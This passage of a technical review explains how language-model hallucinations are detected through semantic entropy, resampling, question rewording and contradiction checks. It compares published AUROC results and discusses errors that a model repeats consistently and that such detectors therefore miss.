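| Self-evaluation (the probability the model gives to "false") | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
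| SAPLMA (a classifier trained on the model's internal activations) | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

SelfCheckGPT was better than guessing on all four models but never the best detector. Perplexity, which needs no extra samples, matched or beat it, whereas Manakul and colleagues found that their two best methods beat perplexity. Answer length may explain the difference. In a short answer, most tokens express the fact in question, while in a biography many improbable tokens only reflect a choice of wording.

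The Qwen3 results complicate the case for isolation. Self-evaluation puts the answer in the model's context and asks whether it is true, yet it beat both versions of SelfCheckGPT by at least 11 points on these models. Perhaps Qwen3 repeats its wrong answers more consistently than Llama does, which would weaken any method based on disagreement. The results also cover only ranking, and a model that ranks its answers well can still make good answers worse when it revises them.

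Results varied even more across tasks. The entailment version's AUROC ranged from 0.50 (no better than guessing) on theorem problems with Qwen3 14B to 0.81 on school mathematics with Llama 3.1 8B. No single AUROC is likely to describe how well SelfCheckGPT works.

These numbers aren't directly comparable to the 93.42 from the biographies, which is a different measure on a set where most sentences were false. Li and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to give each response a single label, and many of their question-answering sets supply a passage or a list of options. They didn't test long biographies or the prompt method, which was the strongest in the original experiment. Their results are good evidence against using SelfCheckGPT by default for short answers, but they don't show how well it finds a false sentence in a long draft by a current model.

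## Asking about one claim many times: semantic entropy and related checks

Chain-of-Verification checks one claim at a time but takes only one answer to each question. SelfCheckGPT collects many answers, but each is a whole new passage that may not mention the claim. The two methods are easy to combine. A program splits the draft into claims and turns each into a question. The model then answers each question several times, with the claim left out of the prompt, and the program measures how well the answers agree.

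Suppose a draft biography says that a chemist went to school in Ghent. If the model writes a new biography, it may leave out her schooling, but nearly every answer to "Where did she go to school?" should name a place. The model has to answer several times because a single guess might match the draft by luck.

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers that match the claim. The best-known is semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread across different meanings.

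### How semantic entropy works

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over a set of outcomes. It is zero when one outcome is certain and rises as more outcomes become similarly likely.

The model first answers a question several times at a temperature above zero. A program then sorts the answers into groups that mean the same thing. If p_1 is the share of answers in group 1, p_2 the share in group 2 and so on, then

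semantic entropy = −(p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + …)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the result is in units called nats. Suppose a model answers a question about someone's birthplace ten times, with six answers of Chicago, three of Boston and one of Denver. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

Other ways of dividing ten answers give the following values.

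| Size of the groups | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| 6, 3 and 1 | 0.90 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

The score is calculated for the question as a whole, so every answer to it gets the same score. In the example, Chicago and Denver both score 0.90, although Chicago came up six times as often. A high score suggests that the model is unsure, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong.

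Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other. The program has to check both directions because "She was born in Ghent in 1931" implies "She was born in Ghent", but the shorter sentence doesn't imply the longer one. It also attaches the question to each answer, since "Paris" makes a claim only when we know the question was about the capital of France. Kuhn and colleagues used a small model trained to recognise entailment. When they labelled 300 answers by hand, its grouping decisions were right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

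The formula above needs only the number of answers in each group. If token probabilities are available, the program can instead add up the probabilities of the answers in each group. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, found that counting works about as well, so the method can also be used with models that provide only text.

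The two papers also combine the groups differently. Farquhar and colleagues weight each group by its probability, as in the formula, while Kuhn and colleagues take a plain average of −ln p over the groups. For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weighted sum is 0.90 and the plain average is 1.34, so the raw scores in the two papers are not comparable.

### Why the wording would mislead

Entropy calculated from the exact wording of the answers counts paraphrases as different answers, so it can overstate a model's uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" half the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. Without grouping, these answers have an entropy of 0.94. A model that gave "Paris", "Rome" and "London" in the same proportions would also score 0.94, although its uncertainty about the capital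 would be far greater. Grouping by meaning lowers the first model's score to 0.33 and leaves the second's at 0.94.

Grouping can also be too strict. In one example, Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of the model's answers were "1 October 1998" and others just "1998". All were right, but a year doesn't entail a date, so the program put the two versions in separate groups and flagged the answer as unreliable.

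This problem should get worse as answers get longer, because two long answers are more likely to differ in some detail. If every answer forms its own group, the entropy is the same whether the answers differ in one detail or in everything. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, report that semantic entropy becomes less effective on longer one-sentence answers. They attribute this to the measure ignoring how similar the answers within a group are and how far apart the groups are. Splitting a draft into claims and asking for very short answers avoids much of this problem.

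### Results on single questions

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of open models from Meta, sampling ten answers to each question. The largest model they tested, with 30 billion parameters, answered about 8,000 trivia questions from memory and a similar number of questions about supplied passages.

| | Trivia from memory | Questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct meanings when the model was right | 1.89 | 1.27 |
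| Distinct meanings when the model was wrong | 3.89 | 1.77 |
| AUROC, number of distinct meanings | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| AUROC, semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |

On the trivia questions, counting the distinct answers was nearly as good as calculating the entropy. The best temperature was 0.5. Lower temperatures gave too little variety, and higher ones made the answers less accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test with six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and school mathematics. The models answered in one sentence, without a supporting passage. For each question, the researchers took ten answers at temperature 1 to calculate the entropy and one more at temperature 0.1, which GPT-4 marked as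 right or wrong.

They compared semantic entropy with the entropy of the wordings, a classifier trained on the model's internal activations, and a method called P(True). P(True) gives the model up to 20 worked examples with the correct verdicts, then shows the model its own sampled answers and asks whether the main answer is true. The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

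| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier on internal activations | 0.687 |

The first and third rows differ mainly in whether the program groups the answers by meaning, so grouping adds about 0.10. The average for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training.

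Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for errors they call confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. But the test counted every wrong answer, including any that the model would repeat each time, and semantic entropy can't detect those. The 0.790 figure therefore probably understates how well the method finds confabulations, but it is the relevant figure for a user who wants to catch every kind of false claim.

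P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues expect it might become more competitive on very capable models. In the later results on Qwen3, self-evaluation beat SelfCheckGPT, which is consistent with that expectation.

### From a biography to a score for each claim

A long answer makes many claims, so a single entropy for the whole answer would be of little use. Farquhar and colleagues considered having the model generate each sentence again several times from the text before it. The new sentences often changed topic, for example from a person's profession to their family, so the entropy would have measured uncertainty about what to mention next. They instead ask the model questions about each claim, which keeps the answers on one topic.

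The procedure for a biography has five steps.

1. A language model lists the factual claims in the biography, each as a separate sentence.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer. It sees the claim and the text before it, but the prompt tells it to avoid yes/no questions and not to use specific facts from the claim.
3. The model that wrote the biography answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. Its prompt contains the user's original request, the biography up to that point and the question.
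4. The program puts the original claim together with the three new answers, groups these four items by meaning and calculates the entropy.
5. The average entropy over the six questions is the claim's score.

The grouping in step 4 is looser than for single questions, because a full claim often contains more than a short answer. Two items count as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts it. GPT-4, the model in this test, declined to answer many questions. If more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the program gave that question the maximum entropy.

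#### What the original claim adds

Without the original claim, the entropy would measure only whether the new answers agree. If a draft gave Ghent and all three new answers gave Bruges, the entropy would be zero and the false claim would look safe. Including the claim makes four items, which can be divided into groups in only five ways by size. This raises the score, though perhaps by less than we would want.

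| The claim and the three new answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All four agree | 0 |
| The claim and two answers agree, and one answer differs | 0.56 |
| The three answers agree with one another but not with the claim | 0.56 |
| Two pairs | 0.69 |
| One pair and two items that match nothing | 1.04 |
| All four differ | 1.39 |

Three new answers that agree with each other and contradict the claim are much stronger evidence against it than a single contradicting answer, yet both cases score 0.56. The score is even higher when one new answer matches the claim and the other two differ from it and from each other. This happens because the formula measures spread without distinguishing the original claim from the new answers. Counting the new answers that disagree with the claim would separate the first two cases, giving three out of three and one out of three. Averaging over six questions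 probably reduces the problem, but it can't remove it.

#### What the model still sees

The model answers with the draft's earlier text in its context, but not the claim itself. The earlier text helps when a question refers to "he" or "the company", but it also means the check is only partly isolated. If a biography has already wrongly called a chemist a botanist, the model answers a question about her degree with that error in its context, and all three answers may agree on botany. Factored verification would remove the earlier text as well.

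Farquhar and colleagues describe writing well-targeted questions as the main source of errors in the procedure. The questions sometimes missed obvious aspects of a claim, so the researchers ran the question-writing prompt twice. A vague question can also produce varied answers when the claim is true, because it has several right answers.

#### The biography test

The test used GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The researchers checked the biographies' 150 claims by hand and found that 45 were false.

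They compared the method with two others. In a plain self-check, they gave GPT-4 the preceding text and the claim and asked whether the claim was likely to be true. In a version of P(True), they gave it a question, the newly sampled answers and the original answer, and asked whether the original was true. They repeated the P(True) check ten times and used the share of yes answers as the score.

Semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC than either. The paper shows these scores in a bar chart, not in the text. But after each method discarded the 20% of answers it rated most suspect, the answers P(True) kept were slightly more accurate than those semantic entropy kept.

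The comparison with P(True) is more informative because P(True) also works from newly sampled answers. It suggests that measuring agreement among those answers worked better than asking the 2023 version of GPT-4 to judge them. The plain self-check was at a disadvantage in a ranking test because a single yes or no allows only two scores. The test also included only 45 false claims about 21 people, and errors about the same person are probably correlated. Farquhar and colleagues didn't compare their method with SelfCheckGPT or with one isolated answer per question, so the test doesn't show how much sampling repeated answers improves on isolation alone.

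### Asking who wrote a paper that may not exist

Language models sometimes cite papers and books that don't exist. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) uses these nonexistent references to compare two ways of asking about a claim.

One can ask the model directly whether a paper exists, or check indirectly by asking who wrote it. In both cases, the model sees the title in a new session, and its answers vary only because of random sampling. The score for the direct question is the share of yes answers out of ten. For the indirect question, the model names the authors three times, then compares the lists in pairs and estimates their overlap as a percentage.

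The paper's example is the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". When asked whether this paper exists, the model answered yes. When asked who wrote it, the model gave Mark Braverman and three others in one answer and Ran Gelles and two others in another, with no name in common.

The direct question gives away the answer that would confirm the claim. It has only two possible answers, and a plausible title may be enough to make the model say yes every time. The model can't answer the indirect question from the title alone, and its guesses at the authors will rarely match. For example, a model that knows nothing about a paper might still say yes nine times out of ten, which would give the paper a score of 0.9. If it picks the authors at random from 20 plausible teams, two of its answers will match only one time in 20. Agrawal and colleagues took the idea from police interviews,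 where detectives question witnesses separately and ask what a suspect was holding instead of whether it was a gun.

If a paper's title is invented, the question "Who wrote this paper?" has a false premise. That would be a flaw in a single verification question, but it does little harm when the model answers several times, because the names it gives will usually differ.

#### Results on invented references

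Agrawal and colleagues chose 200 topics in computer science and had six models list five existing works on each topic, for 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as invented if a Bing search for the exact title found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each scientist's labels matched the Bing results on at least 99. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6% and Llama 2 70B 66.2%.

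For ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, the indirect question separated real titles from invented ones better than any of the three direct questions. For GPT-4, the two approaches were almost equal, with AUROCs of 0.878 for the indirect question and 0.887 for the best direct one. Averaging the direct and indirect scores gave the best result for every model. None of the methods worked well on GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama 2 models.

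The indirect question fails when the title itself suggests an author. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. When asked three times who wrote it, GPT-4 named Hillier and Lieberman each time, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The check can also flag some real papers as invented, because a model may have learned that a paper exists without learning who wrote it.

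These results concern only whether a title is real. A draft can also cite a real paper for something it doesn't contain, and agreement across samples about the paper's authors wouldn't reveal that.

### Writing the same sentence a second time

A program can also have the model write one sentence of the draft again, rather than answer a question, and look for a contradiction between the two versions. Mündler, He and colleagues at ETH Zurich built such a check in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023).

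A small program first reduces a sentence of the draft to a triple, such as (he, was born, 15 August 1955). The model then receives the person's name, the draft up to that sentence and the first two parts of the triple, and writes a new sentence that supplies the third part. Finally, a language model reads both sentences, explains whether they contradict each other and then answers yes or no.

In one example, ChatGPT's draft gave the computer scientist William T. Freeman's date of birth as 15 August 1955, while the new sentence gave 1960. His Wikipedia page gives 1957, so both were wrong.

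Like the biography procedure of Farquhar and colleagues, this check keeps the earlier part of the draft in the context and hides the disputed detail from the model. But it generates only one new sentence for each triple. ChatGPT and GPT-4 generated that sentence at temperature 0, so the variation comes mostly from the changed prompt.

#### How tightly to constrain the new sentence

Mündler and colleagues compared four ways of getting ChatGPT to write a second sentence.

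| Method | Sentences with a contradiction | Precision of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the original sentence | 0.2% | 33.3% |
| Continue the draft from that point | 5.1% | 76.8% |
| Write questions about the sentence and answer them | 10.3% | 81.9% |
| Fill the gap in the triple | 17.7% | 84.2% |

A rephrased sentence keeps the original meaning, so it hardly ever contradicts the original. A free continuation often changes the subject, a problem Farquhar and colleagues met when they considered resampling sentences. Filling the gap keeps the subject the same and lets only the detail vary.

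The questions did worse than the gaps. Mündler and colleagues suggest this is because the specificity of the questions is left to the model. A triple automatically targets a stated detail. This is some evidence for using a template when the claim has a simple form, though better instructions for writing questions might narrow the difference.

#### What a contradiction reveals

If two sentences contradict each other, at least one must be false, but the contradiction doesn't show which. For ChatGPT, both were false in 63.1% of the contradictions. If the draft sentence is the false one in half of the remaining pairs, it is false in about 82% of all contradictions, and the check would cast doubt on a true sentence in the other 18%.

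The main test used 360 descriptions of 30 subjects, including people, places and sports events. Human annotators judged the pairs and found contradictions in 15.7% of GPT-4's sentences, 17.7% of ChatGPT's, 19.0% of Llama 2 70B's and 22.9% of those by Vicuna 13B, a small open model. ChatGPT detected these contradictions with an F1 between 79% and 84%, depending on which model had written the text.

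These scores measure how well a model detects contradictions, not false claims, and a false sentence that the model repeats doesn't count as a contradiction. The scores also depend heavily on which model is the judge. On ChatGPT's text, ChatGPT found 83.2% of the contradictions, Llama 2 70B found 45.8% and Vicuna found 25.1%. A weak model may therefore contradict itself often and fail to detect the contradiction when shown both sentences.

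Mündler and colleagues report that their detector beat SelfCheckGPT, including at finding false sentences when both methods had 20 samples. They compared it only with SelfCheckGPT's versions based on word counts, BERTScore and question answering. These were the three weaker versions in the original biography experiment, so the result doesn't show that the detector would beat the entailment or prompt versions.

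### Rewording the question

A model may give the same wrong answer to a question every time and the right answer when the wording changes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, built a check around this possibility. (They are a different group from the authors of the snowballing experiments.)

In their example, ChatGPT repeatedly answered no to "Is 3691 a prime number?" but yes to "Is the number 3691 prime?" and "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?" Resampling the original question would have found no disagreement.

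SAC3 has the model reword a question ten times, then checks that each rewording means the same as the original. The model answers each rewording without seeing its first answer. A language model then compares each new question-answer pair with the original pair. It needs the questions as well as the answers because "yes" to "Is this number prime?" means the same as "no" to "Does this number have factors other than 1 and itself?" The score is the share of new pairs that don't match the original.

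The method can also use a second model to answer the same questions. Zhang and colleagues used Falcon 7B and Guanaco 33B, two open models, to check answers from GPT-3.5. The table gives the AUROC on 250 questions from each of two datasets, with the answers labelled for correctness by hand.

| Comparison with the original answer | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more answers to the same question | 0.742 | 0.705 |
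| One answer to each of ten rewordings | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Answers from Falcon 7B | 0.830 | 0.675 |
| Answers from Guanaco 33B | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| Rewordings and Guanaco 33B combined | 0.870 | 0.772 |

The first two rows use the same number of answers, so the gain of about 0.07 comes from how the model was asked and not from extra samples. Most of the benefit arrived with the first five rewordings. GPT-4 and PaLM 2, a Google model, showed similar gains of 0.05 to 0.08 on these sets. (The table with those results is labelled as accuracy, but its GPT-3.5 figures for these two sets match the AUROC figures above.)

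Adding a second model helped on HotpotQA but hurt on Natural Questions, where GPT-3.5 was more competitive with the second model. Disagreement from a model that lacks the fact is weak evidence that the original answer was wrong. Using another model also goes beyond self-checking, because it may bring in facts the first model never learned.

#### The near-perfect scores

The best-known SAC3 results are AUROCs above 0.99 on the prime and senator questions from the snowballing experiments, where resampling scored only 0.66 and 0.56. These results are much weaker evidence than those in the table above.

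The test used templated wrong answers, such as "No, it is not a prime number", instead of GPT-3.5's original wording. Every number in the prime set was prime, and the right answer to every senator question was no. A model that answered "yes, it is prime" to every reworded question would therefore contradict all the wrong answers and match all the right ones without checking any divisors. A set with both prime and composite numbers would show whether rewording improves the model's judgement.

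### Tests on newer models

The experiments on invented references, contradictions and rewording used models from 2022 and 2023, so some of their findings may not carry over to current models. The indirect question worked clearly better than the direct one on ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B but no better on GPT-4, which suggests that stronger models may benefit less from indirect questions. Contradictions also became rarer as the models improved, although GPT-4 still had them in about one sentence in six.

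More recent studies have also tested semantic entropy. Li and colleagues included it in OpenHalDet, which covers two Qwen3 models from 2025, though with a different entailment model from earlier versions. Cherif included a version that counts the answers in each group. *SeSE* (2025) compared a new method with both the standard and the counting version. All of these studies measure the spread of answers to the original query, and none repeats the biography procedure, which asks separate questions about each claim.

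Chakrabarti applied semantic entropy to single claims, but in a way that changes what it measures. He compared each claim with 25 complete new answers to the original prompt and sorted the answers into those that entail the claim, those that contradict it and those that do neither. The score is the entropy of the three shares. If all 25 answers contradict the claim, they fall into one group and the entropy is zero, just as it would be if all 25 supported it. A claim about an invented prize also scores zero if none of the answers mentions the prize. A poor result for this version would therefore be weak evidence against a procedure that asks a separate question about the prize and includes the original claim among the answers.

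## Errors that the model repeats every time

Isolated questions and resampling can expose a false claim only if the model gives a different answer when asked again. Sometimes a model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample, which researchers call a self-consistent error. When Agrawal and colleagues asked GPT-4 three times who wrote a book that doesn't exist, it named the same two authors each time.

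### Why a second answer is not a second source

Hiding the draft keeps its errors from influencing the check, but the same model writes both. If the model learned a false birthplace for someone during training, it will probably give that birthplace with or without the draft in its context.

Suppose a model gets 20% of a set of questions wrong. If its errors were independent from one attempt to the next, two answers would both be wrong on only 4% of the questions (0.2 × 0.2). If it always missed the same questions, both would be wrong on 20%. Current models seem closer to the second case on at least one visual task. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested models on clicking the right point in an image, and a second call to the same model repeated 83% of the errors for GPT-6.1, 73% for Gemini 3.8 and 64% for Sonnet 5.5. The percentages for factual claims could be quite different, because locating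 a point isn't the same as recalling a fact.

Let p be the probability that the model gives a particular wrong answer to a question. The samples are independent, so the probability that all n of them give that answer is p^n.

| p | All 5 samples repeat the error | All 15 | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 46% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 86% | 61% |

With enough samples, the model will eventually give a different answer, but this doesn't show that its usual answer is false, because a true answer that it gives 95% of the time will vary just as often. Extra samples improve the estimate of p, the probability that the model gives its usual answer, but they don't change p itself. At p = 0.95, the standard error is about 0.06 with 15 samples and 0.006 with 1,500. If the usual answer is false, a more precise estimate of a high p only makes it look more reliable.

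Temperature affects how often a model repeats an error. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives a one-word wrong answer 90% of the time and a single other answer the remaining 10%. At temperature 0.5, it gives the wrong answer 98.8% of the time, and the chance that 15 samples all repeat it rises from 21% to 83%. The same error can therefore count as self-consistent in an experiment run at one temperature but not in an experiment run at another.

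Rewording a question can also change p, so SAC3's rewordings or an isolated verification question may catch an error that resampling misses. Neither helps if the model gives the same wrong answer to every form of the question.

Comparing a model with a slightly altered copy of itself doesn't seem to provide an independent check either. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared the answers of a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) with those of a copy whose weights had been rounded more coarsely. Disagreement between the two detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.684, while the entropy of the original model's answer alone reached 0.682.

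### When agreement guarantees a right answer

Agreement is evidence of truth if wrong answers tend to vary. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) formalizes this condition. If no single wrong answer ever receives more than half of the total probability of all wrong answers, then no wrong answer can have a probability above 50%, and any answer the model gives more than half of the time must be right. More generally, if the most likely wrong answer receives at most 1/L of that total, agreement above 1/L guarantees a right answer. At L = 1, a single wrong answer can receive the entire total, so no level of agreement guarantees a right answer.

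On questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median estimate of L was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model. These medians correspond to thresholds of 67–75%, so about half of the wrong answers would need a higher threshold. A user also can't calculate L for a new question without knowing which answer is right.

### How often errors repeat, and which detectors miss them

The most direct study of the problem is *Too Consistent to Detect*, by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025). They had models answer questions with greedy decoding and kept the wrong answers. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more answers to the same question at temperature 0.5. They counted the error as self-consistent only if all 16 answers meant the same thing, as judged by the two-way entailment test from semantic entropy.

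The study tested nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science questions (SciQ) and trivia (TriviaQA). Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly.

Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors. Suppose a small model makes 30 errors that vary across samples and 10 that don't, and a larger one makes 10 of each (the numbers are invented). The self-consistent share doubles from 25% to 50%, although the larger model makes half as many errors in total.

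To see how this affects detection, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model. The sets had the same number of errors and the same number of right answers, but the errors in one varied across samples while those in the other were self-consistent. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
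| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Self-evaluation (the model judges whether its answer is true) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The AUROC for a mixture of errors is the weighted average of the AUROCs for each kind. In the invented example, if the larger model had the same AUROC for each kind of error as the smaller one, semantic entropy's overall AUROC would fall from about 0.78 on the smaller model to 0.67 on the larger. An unchanged detector can therefore perform worse as models improve.

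Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy did best on errors that vary across samples and worst on self-consistent errors. Its AUROC on self-consistent errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and both question sets. Self-evaluation scored higher than semantic entropy on these errors in seven of eight comparisons, but lower in all eight on errors that vary. The two methods may therefore complement each other.

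A detector that treats high entropy as a sign of error can have an AUROC below 0.5 on self-consistent errors, because some right answers vary across samples. If every self-consistent error has zero entropy and a share s of the right answers has more, the AUROC is (1 − s)/2. An AUROC of 0.46 would then mean that about 8% of the right answers varied.

### Is the result true by definition?

Tan and colleagues defined self-consistent errors by agreement across samples, so a detector that looks for disagreement has to miss them. The drop in semantic entropy's score from 0.88 to 0.46 therefore mostly follows from the definition. The other results are more informative, because the definition doesn't determine how many such errors a model makes or whether the number falls as models grow. It also doesn't explain why self-evaluation and the classifier got worse, since neither counts disagreements.

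Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) address this circularity in *The Detectability Gap*. They collected three answers to each question from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 write from left to right, while LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, which start with masked text and fill it in over many steps. The questions came from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying popularity.

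If none of the three answers was right, Darshan and colleagues put the question in one of two groups. "Ghost" errors had at least two matching answers, and "Flickering" errors had three different ones. In one Ghost error, LLaDA answered three times that the footballer Masahito Noto plays baseball. The Ghost group is broader than Tan and colleagues' definition because two matching answers are enough.

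A measure of disagreement between the answers distinguished right answers from Flickering errors much better than from Ghost errors, with an AUROC 0.35 to 0.46 higher. But this measure was almost perfectly correlated with the one used to define the groups, so Darshan and colleagues kept the groups fixed and changed how they scored the answers.

| How they scored the answers | Gap between Flickering and Ghost errors |
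|---|---|
| Disagreement between the short answers | 0.35 to 0.46 |
| Differences in the words of the full responses | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Differences in the meaning of the full responses | 0.08 to 0.26 |
| Signals from inside a single response, LLaDA | 0.09 to 0.12 |
| Signals from inside a single response, Dream | 0.04 to 0.16 |

The second and third measures still compare the same three responses, and responses that share an answer tend to share words. Using one batch of samples to define the groups and another to score them shrank the gap on PopQA to 0.07 for wording and 0.02 for meaning, though larger gaps remained on the other two datasets. That test used only LLaDA and 50 questions per dataset. It also can't fully remove the circularity, because a model that repeats itself in one batch will probably do so in the next.

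The single-response test avoids the problem best. A diffusion model revises its answer over many steps, and a trained classifier used the timing and confidence of those steps without information from other samples. Ghost errors were still harder to detect, with a gap of about 0.1 on LLaDA. On Dream, only the PopQA result was statistically significant.

The definition therefore seems to explain most of the original gap, but probably not all of it. The classifier could still detect ghost errors, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.79. This evidence comes only from diffusion models, which work differently from most chatbots.

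Whether an error repeats also depends on the model. On 181 of the 347 questions that both LLaDA and Dream got wrong, LLaDA's error was a Ghost and Dream's was Flickering. The reverse happened on only 17. When asked for Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong answers.

### Sorting errors by consistency and confidence

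Low token probability can signal an error, as can disagreement across samples. A model may repeat an answer but give its tokens low probability, or change its answer each time but give each version high probability. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts errors into four kinds by agreement and token probability, and predicts which detectors can find each kind.

| | Answers vary | Answers agree |
|---|---|---|
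| High token probability | Drift: resampling or a judge | Entrenched: only an independent judge |
| Low token probability | Confabulation: resampling, token probability or a judge | Knotted: token probability or a judge |

A judge here is a language model that rates the answer. It is independent if its training differs enough from the answering model's that it doesn't make the same error.

Chauhan tested this scheme on Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 500 questions from each of four sets and five samples per question at temperature 1. He compared 15 detectors and used the answer key to choose the cut-offs between high and low.

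On TriviaQA, the best detector based on agreement reached an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama 3 8B but only 0.65 for GPT-4o and 0.66 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, as we would expect if stronger models make fewer errors that vary across samples. On PopQA, a judge caught many of the errors that agreement missed. Chauhan compared the best agreement detector with the best judge, GPT-4o, on Llama 3 8B's wrong answers. Of the errors that only one of them flagged, the judge caught 72%, and in those cases the model's answers had agreed.

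He then checked whether particular kinds of question produced the predicted errors. Unanswerable questions should produce Entrenched errors, because the models tend to invent a confident answer instead of declining to answer. Between 62% and 72% of the responses fell into that category. However, for GPT-4o and Gemini, the agreement measure was based on identical text and gave every response the same score. Classifying their answers as consistent is therefore uninformative, and only the 62% for Llama supports the prediction.

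The results on famous subjects are also weaker evidence of Entrenched errors than they seem. Chauhan predicted them for these questions, and 53–87% of the responses were both consistent and confident. But these figures include correct answers, and a model should be consistent and confident when it answers correctly about a famous person.

No kind of detector worked on the unanswerable questions. The best AUROC in each category was between 0.48 and 0.59. GPT-4o's self-evaluation fell from 0.675 on trivia to 0.331, so it rated invented answers as more trustworthy than appropriate responses. These scores are imprecise because there were only about 36 to 60 appropriate responses per model. But the failure makes sense, because a judge, like the model that answered, has no fact to recall.

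### Do detectors measure consistency or correctness?

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) argue that detectors find inconsistent answers, not wrong ones. They tested 16 open models on eight benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, and changed the prompt without changing the question. Depending on the benchmark, they shuffled the answer options, reordered the worked examples or had another model paraphrase the text.

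Changing the prompt barely affected overall accuracy but often changed individual answers. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both scored about 35%. When the prompt changed, Llama 2 13B Chat changed its answers to 61% of the questions, and Llama 3 8B Instruct changed its answers to 31%. On a question about treating a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B gave different answers when the options were reordered, while its Instruct version always chose tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy. A benchmark that asks each question once would not distinguish between the two models' errors.

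For three of the benchmarks, Ganesh and colleagues calculated each model's average detection scores for right answers and for wrong answers, then tested whether the difference held across the 16 models. They did the same for stable answers and answers that changed with the prompt. Three benchmarks and four detectors gave 12 tests of each kind. The difference between stable and changing answers was significant at the 5% level in 11 tests, but the difference between right and wrong answers was significant in only 6.

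This supports a weaker claim than "consistency, not correctness". An adaptation of SelfCheckGPT separated right from wrong answers on two of the three benchmarks. On one of those two, Wiki-FACTOR, it separated right from wrong answers more clearly than stable from changing ones. A p-value doesn't measure how useful a detector is for single answers, as Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge. They tested older models and simple detectors, so the result may differ for newer ones.

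The distinction matters most where wrong answers are stable, as they are for common misconceptions. Ganesh and colleagues found that most errors on TruthfulQA, which tests such misconceptions, survived changes of prompt. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on the same benchmark. Average entropy was 0.06 for right answers and 0.12 for wrong ones, so both kinds hardly varied across samples.

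A model can also repeat an error because the prompt leaves out information it needs. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash answered questions that depended on a definition it had not received. Disagreement across ten samples detected the wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62, which fell to 0.56 when the missing definition gave a common word a new meaning. A model that reads the word in its usual sense will do so in every sample.

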